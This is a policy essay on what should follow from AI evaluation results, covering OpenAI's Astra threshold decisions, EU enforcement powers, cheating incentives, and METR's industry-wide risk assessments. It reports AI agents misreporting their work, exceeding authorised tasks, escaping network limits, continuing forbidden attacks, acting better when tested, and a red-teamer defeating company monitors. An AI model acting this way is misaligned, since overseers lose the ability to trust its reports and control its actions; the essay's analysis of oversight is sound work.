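The developer could dispute the finding or fix the filter and ask for a retest, but it could not suppress the result. If it argued that the test messages were unrealistic, a separate panel of assessors would read the report's sections on them. The arbitration authority, not the panel, would decide whether the developer had to hand over the change history. Any unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record.

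This scheme makes it hard for a company to publish only the flattering parts, because every evaluation has to produce a public statement. It does much less to help outsiders check the work. An academic who doubted the figure for Spanish would have no data to examine, and patients, who bear the risk, would read one of the shortest versions. The IVO could reduce the problem by publishing its method and error rates with the statement, since neither would reveal how the filter works. The scheme also relies on an oversight body with enough expert staff to read the full reports, and on several institutions that do not exist yet. Anonymity may also be hard to achieve because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

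### When an assessor cannot tell

The public statement in this example includes something the IVO could not assess. If the rules allowed only a pass or a fail, the IVO would have to guess. A pass would reward the developer for withholding the records, and a fail would treat missing evidence as evidence of a fault. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to count as a valid result.

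In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models. OpenAI did not share the thresholds it used to classify risk or its reasoning for them. METR classed five of its six high-urgency recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for high risk, as only "partially addressed". Apollo's reports on OpenAI will have to set out the questions Apollo could not assess.

A report should explain why an answer is missing, because the remedy depends on the reason. Someone can order a developer to produce documents it has withheld, but an order will not help if nobody collected the information. The organisation under review may also depend on somebody else for the data. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company to answer data requests about its software and failed to give state auditors complete and timely data. If no reliable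 test exists, the assessor should say so rather than use a poor one.

A developer that expects to fail may still prefer a result of "could not be assessed", especially if journalists and buyers read it as a technicality. The report should therefore state which claim remains unproven. "We could not assess whether the safeguards work" is much harder to dismiss than a note about incomplete documentation.

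## What happens after a result

Programmes attach different consequences to a result, ranging from a report for people to read to a fine for a company. The table lists five consequences in rough order of force.

| Consequence | Who decides | Can the developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Each reader, such as a customer, an insurer or the developer itself | It can publish a reply, but there is no decision to appeal |
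| Duty to respond | The assessor describes the problem, and an overseer judges the response | Yes, by disputing the finding or asking for a retest |
| Safeguard triggered by a capability threshold | Usually the developer, under its own policy | It has no need to, and outsiders have no appeal |
| Bar on release | The developer, or a public authority with legal power | An authority's order, yes, usually in court |
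| Fine | A public authority or a court | Yes, in court |

The order is only rough, because a company may fear a two-month ban more than a fine. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an early draft of the main federal AI bill set a $1 million penalty per violation. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours.

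A duty to respond can be stronger than it sounds if somebody defines what counts as a response. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the assessor describe each serious problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. The retest would also cover anything the fix had broken. The company would then at least know when it had finished, which it would not know from a general instruction to improve.

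### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The best-known threshold decision of 2026 was the one OpenAI made about Astra under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published the framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

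On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing as well as in use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

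OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data. It therefore built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and, in a well-defended operating system, turned an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

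OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI restricted the model's hacking abilities, at first reserving them for a small group of testers.

The threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and release, led to stronger safeguards and kept the most dangerous features from most users. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and then decided that its own safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and no outsider had the authority to overrule it. The decision about safeguards matters most, because under a policy of this kind a dangerous ability is acceptable once the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but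 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other defences, including filters and monitoring, so the overall protection may well be adequate.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it carried on after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sol had done worse in OpenAI's own test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, going after forbidden targets in 56% of trials while Astra did so in none.

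Both results could be right, since the tests used different scenarios. The institute also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour. But a disagreement this large about whether a model stays within its instructions is a good reason to investigate before release. The institute could report its finding but had no power to require an investigation.

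OpenAI has since given a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, the Critical rating. It built the model to find and exploit security flaws, and released it in early November to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI planned to expand access to every approved customer in its programme for authorised security work. There is a sensible case for this, because defenders can use the model to fix flaws before attackers find them. The release also means that OpenAI's Critical rating now mainly determines who gets which abilities, and hardly prevents release at all.

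### The model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes misdescribed what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

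OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence from 2026 that a self-imposed consequence can set back a developer's plans. OpenAI had intended to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, but it cancelled the launch a day before its annual developer conference, without an order from any regulator. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

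It is weaker evidence that OpenAI follows fixed rules. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press reports do not identify them. Without knowing the tests and the scores OpenAI required, outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a limit set in advance or whether managers looked at the results and decided against it. Managers who use their judgement may be stricter than a written rule, but next time they may be more lenient without breaking any rule. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure that month, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a series of further disclosures.

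According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release but will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problems, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. A developer ought to respond to a bad result this way, provided the next round of tests can distinguish a model that has improved from one that has only learned to pass the tests.

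OpenAI has also stopped training for short periods. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a November statement by OpenAI, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI said it was also introducing "safety cases", structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use, and accepted that these would slow its releases. It had built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures give OpenAI better ways to act on a result, but OpenAI still decides when to use them.

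### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can drop a self-imposed rule before it ever has to apply it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic built the new policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

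There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may not have made anyone safer. But the new condition has little to do with what a test finds. The same alarming result could lead to a pause or to nothing, depending on how far ahead Anthropic is at the time. The condition also works badly as a general rule. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so if every developer adopted the condition, at most one would have to pause, and none would when the leading companies are close together.

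A threshold in a company's own policy is therefore a weaker commitment than it looks, even if the company adopts it sincerely. A company has the most to lose from pausing when rivals are close behind, so that is when managers are most likely to revise the threshold. Publishing the policy helps, because at least everyone can see changes such as Anthropic's. To change a threshold set in law, a company would first need to persuade a legislature.

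### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Four articles matter most here.

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company that provides a model.
2. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model, either to check compliance when those documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
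3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its obligations, require it to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers can contest all of this and have a right to be heard. Before requiring measures, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts these, it can make them binding and close the matter. A provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

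These powers cover most of the scale, and they don't depend on a company's goodwill. A British tester who found what the AI Security Institute found in Astra could only publish it, whereas the AI Office could require stronger safeguards on the basis of a similar result and, if necessary, take the model off the European market.

However, the Act does not require developers to pass a test before release. A developer can put a model on sale and see whether the Commission objects, and a careful investigation could easily take longer than the roughly two months between releases. Purely internal use mostly falls outside the rules, which apply to models on the European market. In the Hugging Face attack, the evaluation caused the damage before the model could have gone on sale.

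The fines apply when a provider breaks its obligations, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a required measure, but not when a model scores badly on a test.

### Audits in Illinois and a bill in Congress

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual audits from 2028. By Kalkar and colleagues' account, the auditors must be "competent", but the law does not specify who approves them. As they describe it, companies must undergo an audit but do not have to pass it. An audit could still affect a company if customers, insurers or courts later use it, since a company that ignored a written warning would have trouble claiming that it did not know of the danger.

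The proposed FRONTIER AI Act (its official short title is just the FRONTIER Act) would go further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drew it from their longer discussion draft. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that its duties grow with a company's size:

| Tier | Size | Duty to submit to outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | An annual independent audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework |
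| Very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | The same, plus continuing assessment by licensed verifiers of whether the framework is good enough |

A company could follow a weak framework perfectly, so the difference between the two duties matters. An annual audit of a policy like Anthropic's new one might show only that the company had no duty to pause. The verifiers of very large developers would also have to assess whether following the framework as written keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

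The bill would let the government restrict a model in an emergency. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary that raises concerns about the burden on smaller companies, describes this power as limited to imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could seek an administrative review, but court review of provisional orders would be restricted, except for constitutional claims. This is fair in a real emergency, when months of litigation would defeat the purpose, but it would be much harder to defend if officials used emergency orders routinely.

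Fathom (2026), which has long promoted licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants government to be able to push companies to fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill's limits on early action seem to be its most serious defect. If a verifier reported that a company's safeguards were poor, the government would, on Fathom's reading, have few ways to act until a catastrophe was close. The bill has a mild consequence and an extreme one, with too little in between. Representative Josh Gottheimer objects that outside audits are not enough, and would make government review of the most advanced models compulsory.

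*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. It also reports Trahan's office as saying that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passes the bill before 2028, the audits in Illinois may never begin in their present form.

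### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September asks for several of the same things without legal force. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes it at length, each company commits to four layers of control:

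1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A bad finding therefore ends up with the company's own directors. They may take it seriously, particularly if they fear being sued, but no public body can order them to. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could comply with audits of very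 different quality. One advantage of the accord over the European rules is that it expressly covers training.

The administration has since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. But the companies had under a month to hire auditors, which favours firms they already know. Nobody has announced what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

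Existing law may help enforce some voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it might well consider it deceptive for a signatory to advertise an audit it never commissioned. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether current liability laws can hold AI companies to account, and should report around the beginning of February 2027. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Any of these actions could make a voluntary promise harder to break, but the officials and judges involved have not yet decided anything.

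### When distortion pays

Attaching stronger consequences to a result can give a developer more reason to improve the result without improving the model. The developer might falsify a record, or just give the assessor a version of the model that performs badly on dangerous tasks.

Suppose that a better result is worth *G* to the developer. Someone detects the distortion with probability *d*, in which case the developer loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. If it cares only about the average outcome, distortion pays when

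(1 − *d*)*G* > *dP*.

The left side is the expected gain from distorting a result without being caught, and the right side is the expected penalty. Suppose *G* is $10 million and *d* is 0.1, so that one distortion in ten is discovered. The expected gain is 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million. If *P* is $50 million, the expected penalty is $5 million, and the developer comes out $4 million ahead on average by distorting the result. If *P* is $100 million, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the developer loses $1 million on average. Honesty is the better choice only when *P* exceeds $90 million, which is nine times *G*.

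Better detection can have the same effect. With the penalty at 50, honesty becomes the better choice once more than one distortion in six is caught. A programme that cannot raise its fines could spend money on repeat tests instead, as the regulator's partners did in Gujarat.

Raising the stakes is less effective than it looks, because *G* rises with them. A better result is worth little if a poor one leads only to an awkward paragraph in a system card, but it is worth the whole launch, including the sales and the lead over rivals, if a poor one blocks the release. Suppose a new rule that blocks release after a poor result raises *G* from 10 to 40. With *P* still at 100 and *d* at 0.1, the expected gain is now 36 and the expected penalty is still 10, so a penalty that used to deter distortion no longer does. *P* would have to rise above 360. It will probably rise to some extent, since a developer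 that assessors catch cheating could lose the launch too. But if *G* and *P* both quadruple, both sides of the inequality grow equally, and a developer that found it profitable to cheat still does.

The European fines may be too small to deter cheating on their own. If the Commission detected one distortion in ten, a fine of 3% of turnover would deter only distortions worth less than a third of 1% of turnover, and a frontier release could easily be worth more than that. The Commission can also withdraw the model, which increases *P*. The fines are still better designed than a fine for a bad result, because they punish false information and refused access, which discourages cheating without making a good score more valuable.

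The inequality leaves out, among other things, that many people would not cheat even if they would gain from it, and that an employee who knows about the cheating may report it. It also treats distortion as a definite act that someone can discover, when the easiest kind is a matter of judgement. A team that stops trying to elicit a dangerous ability after two days, because everyone hopes it isn't there, has not falsified anything. An outsider might suspect that the team stopped too early but would struggle to prove it, so *d* is close to zero for this kind of distortion and no realistic penalty will deter it.

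### Results that people ignore

A programme could avoid these incentives by attaching no consequences to its results, but people may then take each new result less seriously. Leicht made this argument around the time OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, when developers were publishing worrying test results alongside new models and releasing the models anyway. If the results showed serious danger, he thought, evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop. If the results only gave early warning about later models, he thought the alarm over current ones was exaggerated and people would remember that when a serious warning came.

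His account is a little out of date, since results did affect both Astra models in 2026, but it still fits the British finding about supply-chain attacks. He suggested that evaluators, or a neutral body that combines several evaluations, should recommend anything from no release to release without limits, and state whether the finding concerns the present model or the direction of progress. This would help readers a great deal. But if people followed the recommendation, it would affect the developer, who would then have the same reason to influence it as to influence a score.

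Attaching consequences to results gives developers a reason to distort them, but without consequences the results may be ignored. A programme can ease this dilemma by punishing concealment severely and treating honestly reported weaknesses leniently, with time to fix them and a retest. This works for most weaknesses but cannot work for the worst. A regulator that learns a model can shut down hospital networks cannot leave it on sale just to encourage candour in the next test.

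## Programmes that report in aggregate and punish no one

A programme can also weaken the incentive to cheat by reporting only on the industry as a whole. If nobody uses the report to sanction or rank companies, a developer seems to have little to lose by being open with assessors. The United States has monitored its schools in much this way since 1969, and METR has begun trying something similar with AI companies.

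### Two separate properties

Aggregate reporting means publishing results for a group but not for its individual members. A programme is non-punitive if nobody uses its results to sanction or rank the parties it assesses. The two often go together, but a programme can have either without the other.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is non-punitive, because no penalty depends on its findings, but it is not aggregate, because it covers one named company. A law that halted all large training runs whenever the estimated risk from the whole industry passed a limit would be aggregate but punitive. The government could enforce it without publishing any individual company's result, but an estimate above the limit would hurt every company.

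Punishment can also be mild and informal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers. A company that copied the best practice of its peers in every area would have scored 54%, three times the median. A low score does not lead to a fine, but such scores let readers rank companies, which is unpleasant for those ranked lowest.

In *Policy Influences on Ambitious Classroom Instruction, Assessment, and Learning*, Hamilton and Martínez reproduce a 2022 grid by Andrew Ho, who studies educational testing. The grid sorts tests by whether the results concern individuals or groups and whether the stakes are low or high. The AI examples in the last column are additions to Ho's grid. In them, the individual is a company or model and the group is the industry.

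| Ho's name | Results for | Stakes | School example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | Individuals | Low | A quiz that tells a teacher what to explain again | A private report to one developer |
| Selection | Individuals | High | A university admission test | OpenAI's threshold tests on Astra |
| Monitoring | Groups | Low | NAEP, or the OECD's international PISA tests | METR's industry-wide assessment |
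| Accountability | Groups | High | State tests that determine how a state treats a school | The imagined law on training runs |

A publisher cannot guarantee that the stakes will stay low. Hamilton and Martínez point out that a school's report card with no formal rewards or sanctions can still become high-stakes once parents and newspapers apply pressure. An industry-wide AI report could also become high-stakes if Congress began citing it to argue for a ban.

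### How NAEP tests a country without testing anyone fully

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) measures what American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 know in subjects such as reading, mathematics and science. *A framework for comparing large-scale survey assessments*, by van Rijn, Por and colleagues, and NAGB's *The Nation's Report Card* together describe the five main steps of the process.

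1. The National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) sets policy. It plans the subjects and grades ten years ahead and decides what a pupil must know to count as "Proficient".
2. The National Center for Education Statistics, an agency within the Department of Education, runs the test. It draws a random sample of schools in each state and then a random sample of pupils within those schools.
3. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions. This is matrix sampling.
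4. Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample represents all pupils, and use a statistical model to allow for some pupils having had harder questions than others.
5. The agency publishes results for the country, the states, some large city districts and groups such as pupils from poorer families. Individual pupils and schools get no score.

Suppose the pool contains 180 questions, far too many for one sitting. The agency samples 900 pupils and gives each of them 20 questions. That produces 900 × 20 = 18,000 answers, or 100 answers to each question. The simplest way to arrange this is to divide the pool into nine blocks of 20 and give each block to 100 pupils at random. (Real designs combine the blocks in more complicated ways, so that statisticians can see how performance on one block relates to performance on another.)

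If 60 of the 100 pupils answer a question correctly, the true figure for the population is probably between 50% and 70%. The average for the whole test is much more precise because it draws on all 18,000 answers. A single pupil's score would be a poor guide to what that pupil knows, because it would cover only a ninth of the material. NAEP never collects enough information to produce good individual results, so it doesn't have to rely on officials to keep them secret.

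Matrix sampling also makes NAEP hard to prepare for. A teacher who wanted to drill pupils for it would have to cover the whole pool of questions, without knowing whether the agency would choose their school.

The separate governing board also matters, because the people who run the test cannot lower the score required for "Proficient" after a disappointing year. States can do this with their own tests, and Wisconsin and others recently did, according to Lynn Olson and Thomas Toch of FutureEd, a research centre at Georgetown University, in *Which of the Following Approaches to State Testing Works for U.S. Schools?*, a written debate with two critics. The separation is limited because the board and the agency are both federal bodies, but METR has no similar arrangement. It decides what to test for, runs the tests and judges how worrying the results are.

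### When state scores rise and NAEP scores don't

States run their own tests, usually with higher stakes than NAEP. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, schools faced consequences if too few pupils scored as proficient on the state test, and the required share was supposed to reach 100% by 2014. Pupils who have learned more should also score higher on NAEP, so if scores rise only on the state test, part of the increase is probably score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in the ability the test is meant to measure.

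The clearest example is Kentucky, which in the early 1990s introduced a test that could bring schools cash rewards or sanctions. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared it with NAEP in a RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain for two years, but barely changed on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests between 1992 and 1996, but the gains on the state test were roughly three and a half to four times as large.

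In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found that the gap between white pupils and pupils of colour was shrinking fast on the Texas state test, but was larger and growing slightly on NAEP.

There are other possible explanations. Pupils may not try very hard on NAEP because the results have no consequences, but if they try equally little every year, their scores should still rise when they learn more. The tests also cover somewhat different material, which is harder to dismiss as an explanation. But Kentucky had modelled its test partly on NAEP, and an improvement in reading that disappears on a different reading test is not worth much.

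High stakes can also produce real learning. Dee and Jacob (2011), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, used NAEP, a low-stakes test, to estimate the effect of the 2001 law. They found that by 2007 fourth-grade mathematics scores were about 0.23 standard deviations higher than they would have been without the law, but found no similar evidence of a gain in reading. Officials who looked only at state scores could not have distinguished these gains from inflated ones. A low-stakes test is most useful here as a check on high-stakes tests, and a programme for AI models could use one in the same way.

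However, NAEP is weak evidence that anonymity makes people honest, because it publishes results for named states, and governors care about them. Its results are trustworthy mainly because an outside agency chooses the pupils at random and gives them questions their teachers have not seen, so schools have little opportunity to cheat even if they want to.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation has a better-known system that does rely on candour. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had nearly made the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines.

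The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong and leaves their name so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details and add the account to a database that anyone can search.

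If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

This system is non-punitive, but unlike NAEP, which reports in aggregate, it collects and publishes individual reports of particular events, with the names removed. The details make a report useful, since another crew can learn from an account of a confusing clearance but not from an average number of errors. The system is poor at measuring how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. A sudden increase in reports about one airport may mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

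### METR's assessment of the whole industry

METR's programme resembles NAEP in what it publishes and aviation reporting in how much it depends on the people it assesses. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) sets out the aim of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control. METR would examine each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine these assessments into a public report on the industry. It planned to use capability tests of the most advanced models, evidence of their real-world effects, extrapolation, and information requested from the companies.

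The idea grew out of METR's evaluation of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

METR carried out the first industry-wide exercise in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four. Writing separate reports deals with a problem that Olson and Toch see in school testing, where people expect one test both to compare schools for the public and to show teachers how to help each child. Olson and Toch think a single test cannot do both well.

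The central finding in METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) concerns "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

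METR reached this conclusion by asking three questions.

1. *What could the agents do?* They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to check. They were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR based this on six benchmarks, information about how the companies used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.
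2. *Would they attempt anything harmful?* On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
3. *Could they get away with it?* The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality, and it was possible to disable or fool them.

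For the second question, METR collected real incidents and rated each one on how far the agent had overreached and how deceptive it had been. Some incidents came from published system cards, some from cheating on METR's own tests, and some from private reports by the companies. An aggregate programme might be better than a public audit at getting such private reports, because a company may be willing to describe an embarrassing failure if the public won't learn whose it was.

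For the third question, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attacks in notes that nobody monitored. An AI agent would have had to plan them in its written reasoning, where the monitors would have caught it almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find such attacks very hard to carry out.

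The exercise has since expanded. METR's *Featured Research* page adds Amazon to the companies that have taken part in its pilot risk assessments.

### The argument for candour

The case for this kind of programme can be stated in four steps.

1. Companies distort or withhold results that can hurt them.
2. A result can hurt a company only if people can connect it to that company and act on it.
3. Aggregate, non-punitive reporting prevents people from doing so.
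4. Therefore, companies will distort and withhold less under aggregate, non-punitive reporting.

The test scores in Kentucky and the pollution readings in Gujarat are good evidence for the first premise. Aggregate reporting works by reducing *G* in the last section's inequality, the gain from a better result.

But the conclusion follows only if companies hold back mainly because they fear the result, and often they have other reasons. In the November assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Aggregation protects some of this information, such as one company's exact rate of progress, which an average could hide. It doesn't protect a training technique, because a rival can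 use the technique without knowing who invented it.

Reporting in aggregate also does not change how the models themselves behave. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) notes that models typically know when they are being tested and behave better during the test.

Named reports can be candid too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards, under an arrangement described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require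 narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

The November report is a weaker example of candour about bad news. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well have welcomed that estimate.

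There is some evidence that aggregate reporting attracts companies that would otherwise stay away. Up to September 2026, METR's list of risk assessments included many reports devoted to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but none devoted to those of Google or Meta, which took part only in the industry-wide report. This is only suggestive, because METR may not have had time for separate reports on them. Still, aggregation probably does more to get hesitant companies to join than to make willing ones more candid.

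### Too few companies to hide among

A NAEP sample contains thousands of pupils, while METR's first exercise had four companies. When so few companies take part, a published total can reveal a lot about each of them.

Suppose METR published numerical estimates and reported an average risk of 5.75% across the four companies. Their figures would add up to 23%. A company that knows its own figure is 1% could work out that the other three total 22%, so at least one rival has a serious problem. If a fifth company then joined and the average rose to 6% while the first four figures stayed the same, the five would add up to 30%. Anyone could subtract 23% from that to find the newcomer's figure, 7%.

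METR reports mostly in words, which makes it harder to work out one company's results by subtraction, but readers can still match a description to a known incident. Its summary also names Anthropic as the company whose monitors the researcher defeated, and METR had already published a separate report on that test in March. The other companies appear only in the finding that monitoring systems varied in quality. The company that gave assessors the closest look is therefore the easiest to embarrass, which is the opposite of what the programme needs.

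One reply is that a company does not need complete anonymity. Rivals and well-informed journalists will make good guesses, but a regulator or a court usually needs more than a guess to act. That seems right, so aggregation still offers some protection from fines and lawsuits, even when it does little to prevent gossip.

METR can also reduce the risk of leaks. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, restricts details about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them use codenames in conversation (METR, 2026). These rules cannot stop anyone from drawing inferences from what METR publishes, and a court order might override them. METR also had to produce reliable results for each company in order to assess the industry, whereas NAEP has no reliable scores for individual pupils.

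The best remedy is a larger group, and Amazon's participation helps a little. A programme could also fix its membership for each cycle and avoid publishing figures that readers can compare before and after a company joins. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so publication rules can't make the group large.

### Members who can leave

Companies take part in METR's exercise voluntarily, and the terms of the first round let them withdraw silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. The company with the worst results has the strongest reason to withdraw. If three companies have a risk of 1% and a fourth has a risk of 20%, the average is 5.75%. If the fourth leaves, the average falls to 1% and the industry appears to have become much safer, although no company's risk has changed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew in early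 2026.

Voluntary membership can be defended because METR has no power to compel companies, and partial information is better than none. METR could still publish which companies it invited and which of them finished. Readers would then know if the average left a company out, and withdrawing would attract some suspicion.

Congress made taking part in NAEP's main reading and mathematics tests a condition of some federal education funding, so a state with poor schools cannot easily drop out. A government that buys a lot of AI could similarly require its suppliers to take part in an evaluation programme. Governments could instead reward companies for reporting, as in aviation, where a pilot who reports a mistake gets protection from a penalty. A company that tells METR about a dangerous failure gets no legal protection.

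### Nobody to hold responsible

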